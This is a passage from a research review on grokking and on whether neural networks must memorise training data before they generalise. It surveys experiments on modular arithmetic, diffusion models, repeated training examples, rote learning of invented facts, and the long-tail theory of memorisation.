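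For p = 113, half of the division table is 6,328 pairs. The network chooses among 115 symbols (the 113 numbers, a division sign and an equals sign), so a lookup table needs

6,328 × log₂ 115 ≈ 6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits

and a network with room for it needs

43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,200 weights.

Many networks well above the size needed to store the table generalised without a measured delay, which suggests that room for the table isn't all that determines whether a network memorises first. For p = 107, the table takes about 38,400 bits. A transformer with 136,800 weights has room for about 2.8 times as much, yet at least one of its ten runs generalised with no delay.

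Song and Ye attribute this to speed. The time a network takes to memorise random data depends mainly on f, the share of its capacity that the data would fill:

memorisation time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs

When the data fill 40% of a network's capacity, memorising them takes about 1,000 epochs. In a network four times as large, the same data fill 10% of the capacity, and memorising them takes about 37 epochs, which is 28 times faster. Generalisation becomes only about 4.7 times faster. Small networks therefore generalise before they could memorise the data, while large ones memorise first.

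How much a larger model speeds up generalisation seems to depend on the setting. In Kataria's networks, doubling the width roughly quadrupled the number of weights but made generalisation only about 1.2 times faster.

### The point where the two speeds cross

If speed determines the order, a delay should appear at the size where memorising becomes as fast as generalising. Song and Ye compared this crossing point with the smallest network that showed a delay in all ten runs. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the primes fell in almost the same order on both measures (rank correlation 0.988). But the delay typically began in networks 32% smaller than the crossing point. When Song and Ye varied the weight decay, the typical difference was 63%. The crossing point therefore indicates how the onset of grokking shifts between primes, but needs a separate correction for each training setting.

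Larger primes give larger tables, which take longer to memorise, while the rule takes slightly less time to learn at a given network size. The fitted formulas imply that above p ≈ 168, generalisation is faster than memorisation at every network size. This prediction was roughly right. A few network sizes still showed a delay in all ten runs at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

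For p = 197, the largest network had about ten million weights. That is enough to store its training answers more than 50 times over if the capacity estimate holds at that size, though Song and Ye measured capacity only in networks with up to about 21,000 weights. Across 18 network sizes, 146 of 177 runs had no delay, and the longest delay was six epochs. A network can therefore have ample room to memorise and still generalise almost as soon as it fits its training examples. Consistent delays returned when Song and Ye reduced the training share from 50% to 40% or less.

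The way Song and Ye measured accuracy weakens the case for a difference in speed. They scored training accuracy with dropout switched on but test accuracy with it switched off. Dropout makes a network's answers worse, so training accuracy looked lower than it would have with dropout off. When scored without dropout, the networks memorised random data 2 to 14 times faster. The difference was largest in the narrowest networks, where generalisation is supposed to be faster than memorisation.

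The correction could change whether memorisation or generalisation comes first. The fitted formulas predict that a network with 137,600 weights and p = 113 takes about 1,000 epochs to memorise and 190 to generalise. If memorising were really 14 times faster, it would take about 75 epochs and come first. Some runs recorded as having no delay may therefore contain a memorisation phase. Measuring both accuracies without dropout would show whether they do.

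However, a network counts as having a consistent delay if, in all ten runs, training accuracy reaches 99% at least one epoch before test accuracy reaches 98%. For p = 113, the shortest delays near the onset were only two or three epochs, far shorter than the long plateaus grokking is known for. Some networks above the onset may therefore also generalise without a real memorisation phase.

Song and Ye note that memorisation and generalisation may interfere with each other. They measured generalisation time in ordinary runs, where the network can also memorise, so that time already includes any effect memorisation has on learning the rule. Their comparison can suggest which process finishes first, but it can't show how long generalisation would take if memorisation were impossible. The random data are also an imperfect substitute for the division table, because Song and Ye randomised the questions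 as well as the answers. Randomising only the answers would make a closer comparison.

### Tasks on which generalisation comes first

The rule in modular arithmetic may be unusually hard to find. Howe trained transformers on two artificial grammars in which a verb has to agree with its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are here", where the noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is not the subject. The networks generalised almost immediately. Typical test accuracy peaked at 90% by epoch 500, then fell to 73% with further training. Small versions of sparse parity also showed no delay. Howe concludes that on these tasks the rule is easier to learn than a lookup table.

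The fall in accuracy suggests that the networks memorised later and that this displaced the rule they had learned, but Howe didn't test this directly. The result also comes from two grammars at a single scale, and the peak of 90% is below the near-perfect generalisation seen on modular addition. Still, if memorisation began after the peak, it can't have been a step towards it.

Larger models show more clearly the order in which generalisation comes before memorisation. Diffusion models generate images or text by learning to remove noise from examples. A diffusion model that minimised its training error perfectly would only reproduce its training examples. Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that models large enough to do this first learn to generate new examples of good quality and only later start to copy. Copying begins after a training time proportional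 to the number of training examples. Stopping training before then gives a model that generalises without copying.

In a related experiment, described in Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), two models trained on non-overlapping sets of face photographs generated nearly identical images before either began to copy its training images. The similarity must therefore come from what the two sets have in common, not from stored examples. Kataria writes that diffusion models instead memorise training images early and generalise later. Kataria's own experiments cover only modular arithmetic, so the direct measurements by Favero and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point.

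Favero and colleagues also trained diffusion models on a simple artificial grammar, where they could check which rules a model had learned. The models generalised gradually, learning the deeper rules later, so a model that starts to copy early may do so before it has learned the whole grammar. Here too, a larger training set gives the model more time to learn before it starts to copy.

Researchers had noticed this order before anyone described grokking. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared image classifiers trained on real data with classifiers trained on noise, which a network can fit only by memorising. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise afterwards. Some forms of regularisation slowed the fitting of noise but still let the networks learn from real data. Song and Ye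 note that the 2017 study also found that increasing network size sped up fitting more for noise than for real data, which matches their explanation of why large networks memorise first.

In image and language tasks, partial patterns already improve a network's answers to new examples, so it can generalise a little from the start. On modular addition, by contrast, a partly built rule may hardly affect test accuracy, so the network can finish memorising before it generalises. If so, memorising first would be a feature of tasks whose rule must be nearly complete before it is useful.

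### Speed and necessity

If generalisation always required prior memorisation, changing the amount of data, the network size or the task could not reverse their order. The diffusion models and the networks trained on new examples are good evidence that the order can change, because neither result depends on closely matched accuracy curves from a small training set. A universal requirement is therefore very unlikely. The results on training share and network size suggest that on modular arithmetic, too, memorisation usually comes first because it is faster.

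The conditions that reverse the order also make the rule easier to learn or the examples harder to store. Results under these conditions are therefore weaker evidence about a network that has barely enough data, such as one trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. That network could still depend on memorisation even though one trained on 60% of the pairs doesn't.

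## Experiments in which memorisation or repetition helps

The networks that learned five-digit addition trained on a stream of new examples with almost no repeats. On some harder tasks, a network trained this way learns nothing within its training budget, while one trained repeatedly on a smaller set of examples succeeds. This is the best experimental support for the step hypothesis, if the benefit comes from memorising the repeated examples and not just from reusing them.

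### Repeated examples compared with new ones

In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) fixed the total number of examples that a transformer processed and varied how many of them were distinct. The tasks included finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million and multiplying two such numbers modulo 67. They scored the GCD networks by how many GCDs from 1 to 100 the networks recognised, and counted multiplication as learned at 99% test accuracy.

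| Distinct training examples | Divisors recognised, out of 100 (about 1 billion examples processed) | Networks that learned multiplication (600 million processed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 62 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 60 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 37 | 0 of 30 |
| unlimited | 27 | 0 of 30 |

On multiplication, the networks with unlimited data always answered 0, and none of the networks that Charton and Kempe trained on two billion examples learned the task either. The result was similar but weaker on a third task, calculating the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices, where four of 30 networks trained on repeated examples reached 99% accuracy, compared with none of five trained on new ones.

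Charton and Kempe then combined the two kinds of data in what they call two-set training. They picked a small set of examples at random, drew a fixed share of the training examples from it, and took the rest from a much larger supply. For GCDs, a quarter of the training examples came from a set of 50,000, each seen about 3,000 times, and the rest were new. These networks recognised 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for networks trained only on new examples. On multiplication, 15 of 26 networks learned the task when a quarter of their examples came from a repeated set of 2.5 million.

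The choice of repeated examples made little difference, as sets of easy problems or problems with rare answers mostly worked no better than a random set. The effect also appeared with several versions of the optimiser and, unlike most grokking, both with and without weight decay.

### Did the networks memorise the repeated examples?

The networks that learned multiplication from 25 million examples probably couldn't have memorised them all. Storing one of 67 possible answers takes about 6.1 bits, so storing all the answers would take about 150 million bits. At the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye measured, a network with 35 million weights can hold about 27 million bits. Their measurements come from much smaller networks, but the capacity would have to be more than five times this estimate for all the answers to fit.

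Memorisation is more plausible in two-set training, because storing the repeated set of 2.5 million multiplications would take only about 15 million bits, and storing 50,000 GCD problems would take far less. But two further experiments suggest that the benefit doesn't come from keeping examples memorised.

In one experiment, Charton and Kempe regularly replaced the repeated GCD examples with others. Networks that used each set only 25 times still recognised 62 or 63 divisors, about as many as with a permanent set of similar size. They may have memorised each set for a while, but they didn't need the same examples throughout training.

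In the other experiment, the team put repeated and new examples in separate batches of 64. The networks saw each repeated example as often as before, so they had as many opportunities to memorise it. But they never recognised more than 15 divisors, and their accuracy on multiplication stayed around 4%. If memorisation alone produced the benefit, separate batches should have preserved more of it. The benefit seems to depend on how repeated and new examples combine within a single update.

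In a smaller experiment, Charton and Kempe trained ten networks to find the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices from 200,000 examples. After about ten passes through the data, six networks began to overfit, meaning that their test loss rose while their training loss kept falling. These six never got beyond about 2% accuracy. The other four learned the task first, reaching over 95% accuracy, and overfitted only much later. Under the step hypothesis, we would expect networks to overfit before they learn the rule. The result fits the obstacle hypothesis better, although a network that fails to find the rule for some other reason may also overfit sooner.

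Charton and Kempe conclude that repetition, "and possibly memorization", helps learning. They report no delay like the one in grokking. Their experiments are strong evidence that some networks need repetition to learn within a given training budget, but they don't show that those networks went through a memorisation phase.

### Why using a batch twice can help

In theory, repetition might help for several reasons, the simplest of which requires using each example only twice. According to *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), training twice on the same batch can let a network find patterns that are much harder to find when every batch is new.

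The first time a network trains on an example, the update depends on the difference between the right answer and the network's output. This leaves a trace of the right answer in the weights, so when the same example returns, the output depends on the right answer too. The second update therefore contains more complicated terms, such as the square of the right answer. A feature of the input may be unrelated to the answer on average but related to its square, in which case only the second update reveals it.

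This is a kind of memory, since the network has to retain something about the example between its two uses. But one update may leave only a faint trace, which is much less than the network needs to reproduce the answer. On sparse parity, every answer is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and contains no information. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, point out that the theory cannot explain a benefit on such tasks, including modular addition, yet small datasets speed up learning on them too.

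The team showed this most clearly on sparse parity with 20 digits, six of them relevant. They computed every update from the whole training set, so a network used each example once per step, whatever the size of the set. A network trained on 16,384 strings learned the task in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible strings needed more than 2,000, and each of those steps took 64 times as much computation. Both networks repeated their examples at the same rate, so the smaller set must have helped for some other reason.

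### Chance patterns and the size of the layers

Liu and colleagues attribute the speed-up to chance patterns in small samples. A meaningless pattern gives the right answer for half of all parity strings, but in a sample of 100 strings it is typically right for about 45 or 55. In a sample of 10,000, it is usually right for within about half a percentage point of 50%. A small sample therefore seems to contain stronger patterns, and these make the weights in the network's output layer grow faster at the start of training.

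That growth is useful even though the patterns are not. The updates to the first layer, which has to find the relevant digits, are proportional to the weights in the output layer, so if the output weights start out tiny, the first layer hardly learns until they have grown.

For a simplified network with a single neuron and two relevant digits, the team proved that a first phase on a small sample followed by training on all strings reduces the total number of steps. Within the range that the theorem covers, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

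number of steps ∝ (N × d)^(1/4)

where N is the size of the small sample and d is the length of the strings. Making the sample 16 times smaller halves the number of steps.

If this explanation is right, the answers in the small set don't have to be correct. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on a small set with random answers, then switched them to a large set with the true ones. On sparse parity, these networks learned the task about as quickly as networks that started with a small set of true answers. Transformers also learned modular addition faster after first training on random answers.

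This is an unusually direct test of what early training contributes. What a network stores about random answers can't be part of the rule, so the benefit must come from a change in the weights that doesn't depend on what the examples contain. In the theorem, the first phase ends while the output weight is still small, so the network doesn't have to fit its training examples at all.

Adjusting a network's starting weights can also give it the benefit of a small dataset. When the team made the starting weights of the first layer smaller and those of the other layers larger, networks trained on all strings did as well as those trained on 16,384. In transformers, similar adjustments to the attention weights reduced the difference but didn't always remove it. A small dataset therefore seems to compensate for starting weights that are badly proportioned between layers. This supports a weak version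 of the step hypothesis, in which early training on a fixed set prepares the network to learn the rule but memorisation has no special role.

### Learning one case first

Another theory comes closer to the step hypothesis, because in it the network learns about one particular input and then builds on that knowledge. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which each input is a sequence of random vectors and the correct answer is a fixed transformation of the last one. The network has to learn both the transformation and that only the last vector matters. At first it weights all the vectors equally, so the last one contributes very little. Each part is hard to learn without the other, which again produces a plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

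The team then put the same special vector in last place in a share p of the sequences. For vectors of d numbers, they found that

length of plateau ∝ 1 / √(p² × d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, repeating the special vector in a quarter of the sequences cuts the plateau to about half its original length, and repeating it in half of the sequences cuts the plateau to about a quarter. The improvement also appears on test sequences that don't contain the vector.

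The network first learns what to do with the repeated vector. In doing so, it learns to concentrate on the last position, which makes the transformation easier to learn for every other vector. In this experiment, learning about one case helps the network build a general solution.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that the advantage of repetition is temporary. The network still learns the task without it, only later, and in the long run repetition slows learning. The network also does not memorise whole examples, because all the vectors other than the repeated one are new in each sequence.

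### Repetition in language models

Repetition can also help in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing large language model further on a narrower set of examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions to problems. They fixed the number of weight updates at 51,200 and varied how many different solutions the model saw. The table gives the results for Olmo3-7B, which has seven billion weights, averaged over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. A token is a word or part of a word.

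| Passes through the data | Different solutions | Test accuracy | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% |

Test accuracy rose as the model memorised its training solutions and levelled off once it had memorised them completely. Kopiczko and colleagues describe the cause as an open problem. Complete memorisation added little, since nearly 90% of the improvement had come by eight passes, when the model still predicted 8% of the training tokens wrongly. It did harm in a smaller model, where accuracy peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

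Part of the benefit comes from the model finishing more of its answers. After a single pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the model may mainly have learned when to stop.

In a separate comparison, models fine-tuned on solutions with wrong final answers did about as well as those fine-tuned on correct ones, and sometimes better. The team suggests that repetition brings out abilities the model already had from its original training. If so, the results provide little evidence about whether a network has to memorise before it can learn a new rule.

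Repetition is much less useful in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. According to earlier work cited by Kopiczko and colleagues, a few passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but the value of further passes falls sharply. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studies the harm from repetition in models with 34 to 344 million weights. The repeated share of the training text stays at 10%, made up of either many documents repeated a few times or a few documents repeated often. The damage depends on both the number of repetitions and the amount of text repeated.

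### Learning by rote before learning the meaning

Most of these experiments do not show whether the networks memorised anything. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* makes memorisation a separate first phase. Its experiments use invented facts (for example, Cody Ross is the mother of Gene Finley) so that no model could have learned them beforehand. Each of five relations, such as "mother" and "author", has 100 facts.

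In the first phase, a language model learns pairs of names, each joined by a meaningless symbol that stands for the relation. In the second, it learns to answer an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for some of the pairs. The experiment then tests whether the model can answer such questions about the remaining pairs, which it has seen only with the symbol.

After 20 passes in the first phase, a model with 1.5 billion weights gave the right name for 36% of ordinary questions. One pass over 50 facts per relation, all with the same wording, then raised this to 76%. The other seven models, with up to 14 billion weights, also improved, and the benefit extended to questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

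The model generalised better when it had memorised the facts more thoroughly. For the "author" relation, it correctly answered 35% of differently worded questions after three passes in the first phase, 89% after six and 98% after ten. If the model had memorised the facts well, a single fact with a single question was enough to bring accuracy to about 75%.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. When a prompt contained only the first name, or asked about an unrelated relation, the model did not become more likely to produce the memorised name. Models that had memorised the pairs without the symbol did not generalise. The second phase therefore seems to teach the model that the symbol and the question mean the same thing.

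This is a clear case of a model generalising from what it has memorised, but the task makes that almost inevitable. No rule determines who Gene Finley's mother is, so a model must have stored the fact to answer the question. The model generalises to new ways of asking for the fact. It can do so from one example because it already learned in pretraining what "mother" means and how people ask about mothers.

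Even here, a separate phase of rote learning wasn't necessary. With the same ten wordings of each question, ordinary fine-tuning and the two-phase method both reached about 90% accuracy, though the two-phase method needed only half as many training tokens.

The study also tested whether rote learning helps a model combine facts. The model first memorised who was whose mother, then learned where the children had studied, and finally had to say where a given woman's child had studied. Accuracy was 14% both without rote learning and after 15 passes of it, but 36% after 20. When the model only had to choose from a list of answers, accuracy was 16% after both 15 and 20 passes. This is weak evidence that memorisation helps reasoning, because the benefit appeared at only one setting and on only one of the two measures.

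### When memorisation depends on the rule

Memorisation can also depend on generalisation. Du and colleagues trained networks partly on wrong answers and found that the networks learned the rule first, then used parts of it to recall the wrong answers. On questions about two linked facts, the connections that mattered most for correct reasoning were largely a subset of those that mattered most for recalling the wrong answers. When a network had memorised a false answer to an addition problem and the prompt supplied the first digit of the true answer, the network completed the rest of the true answer almost perfectly.

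A network may store an exception more easily as a correction to a rule it already has than as a separate entry. Du and colleagues still expect generalisation to fail when the share of wrong answers is high enough.

### The long-tail argument

The best-known theoretical case for memorisation concerns examples that no general rule covers, rather than memorisation as a step towards a general rule. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Feldman argues that a system must store some individual examples to be as accurate as possible on data with many rare subtypes.

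Suppose we train a network to identify birds from 10,000 photographs. Nine tenths of all bird photographs show common species. The remaining tenth is divided equally among 1,000 rare subtypes with a distinctive appearance, so each subtype makes up one photograph in 10,000. Each subtype will therefore appear once on average in a random training set. By the Poisson approximation, about 368 subtypes will be missing, about 368 will appear exactly once, and the rest will appear more than once.

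If a rare subtype appears in only one photograph and its name can't be worked out from other birds, a network can only learn the name from that photograph. A network that stores the photograph and its label can recognise the next bird of that kind, while one that ignores isolated examples will usually get it wrong. The subtypes that appear once make up 3.68% of all bird photographs, so ignoring them lowers test accuracy by up to 3.68 percentage points.

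The network can't store only the useful examples, because a mislabelled photograph may look as isolated as one of a rare subtype. Storing a mislabelled photograph usually does little harm, since few new photographs resemble it. Ignoring a real subtype does more harm. When there are many rare subtypes, the network therefore does best by storing isolated examples in general, including some mislabelled ones.

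Feldman's definition of memorisation fits this argument. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network answers it correctly after training on it, minus the probability if the example is left out of training. If these are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. An ordinary example has a score near zero, because the network can answer it correctly without training on it.

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by training many image classifiers on different random parts of the same datasets and comparing those trained on a given image with those that were not. Removing the images with high memorisation scores lowered accuracy on new images. They also found pairs of a training image and a test image where training on the first made classifiers much more likely to recognise the second. The two images often looked very similar, as the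 long-tail argument predicts.

*When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown et al., 2021) constructs tasks on which every sufficiently accurate learning method must retain almost all the information in many of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. This can happen because the learner cannot determine in advance which details will matter. The proof applies to any training method and any type of model, so changing either cannot remove the need for memorisation on these tasks.

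None of this requires a memorisation phase, because a network could learn the common species first and store the rare birds last. It also doesn't apply to modular addition, which has no rare subtypes. A network that has learned the rule can answer a pair even if the pair wasn't in its training set, so every pair then has a memorisation score close to zero. During the plateau, the training pairs would have scores close to 1.

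### When exceptions point to a better rule

Storing exceptions can do harm if they are evidence for a rule that the network hasn't found yet. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat et al., 2024) analyses this problem, which arises when the training data contain a spurious cue, a feature that usually goes with the right answer but has nothing to do with it.

Suppose a network has to detect an illness in 1,000 X-ray images, and in 950 of them the type of scanner predicts the diagnosis. The network can learn to recognise the scanner and memorise the other 50 images. Its training error is then zero, so nothing pushes it to learn the signs of the illness, and it will fail at a hospital that uses its scanners differently. If it could not memorise the 50 exceptions, its errors on them would keep pushing it towards a better rule.

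Bayat and colleagues propose a training method that counteracts this. For each example, the method uses predictions from networks that were not trained on it to estimate whether a network could answer it only by memorising it, and adjusts the training loss accordingly. This improved accuracy on test data in which the spurious cue no longer worked.

This is the obstacle hypothesis in a different setting, and the same mechanism may slow learning on modular addition. It is better evidence for that mechanism than the failure of Howe's networks under random grouping, because the grouping disrupted more than memorisation.

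The result is compatible with the long-tail argument. Storing the only photograph of a rare bird helps because there is nothing more general to learn from it. There is something more general to learn from an X-ray that contradicts the scanner, and storing the X-ray hides this. A network's training error alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, since memorising reduces it equally in both.

### Which results concern a memorisation phase

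Only the experiments on repetition bear directly on whether early memorisation helps a network find a rule. The rote-learning study imposes an early memorisation phase, but on facts the model has to store anyway. The long-tail argument and its tests concern what a network has stored by the end of training.

The repetition experiments are stronger evidence that training on a limited set helps than that memorising it helps. The multiplication result is the strongest evidence that early training on a fixed set contributes something, because no network learned the task from new examples alone. The random-answer experiments suggest why a network might need repetition without needing to memorise, but Liu and colleagues didn't run them on Charton and Kempe's tasks.

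Two tests would help to settle the question for multiplication. The first is to measure a two-set network's accuracy on its repeated examples just before its test accuracy starts to rise. If it is no higher than on new examples, the network has not memorised the repeated ones. The second is to give the repeated examples random answers for the first part of training. If the network still learns to multiply, it did not need the right answers to those examples.
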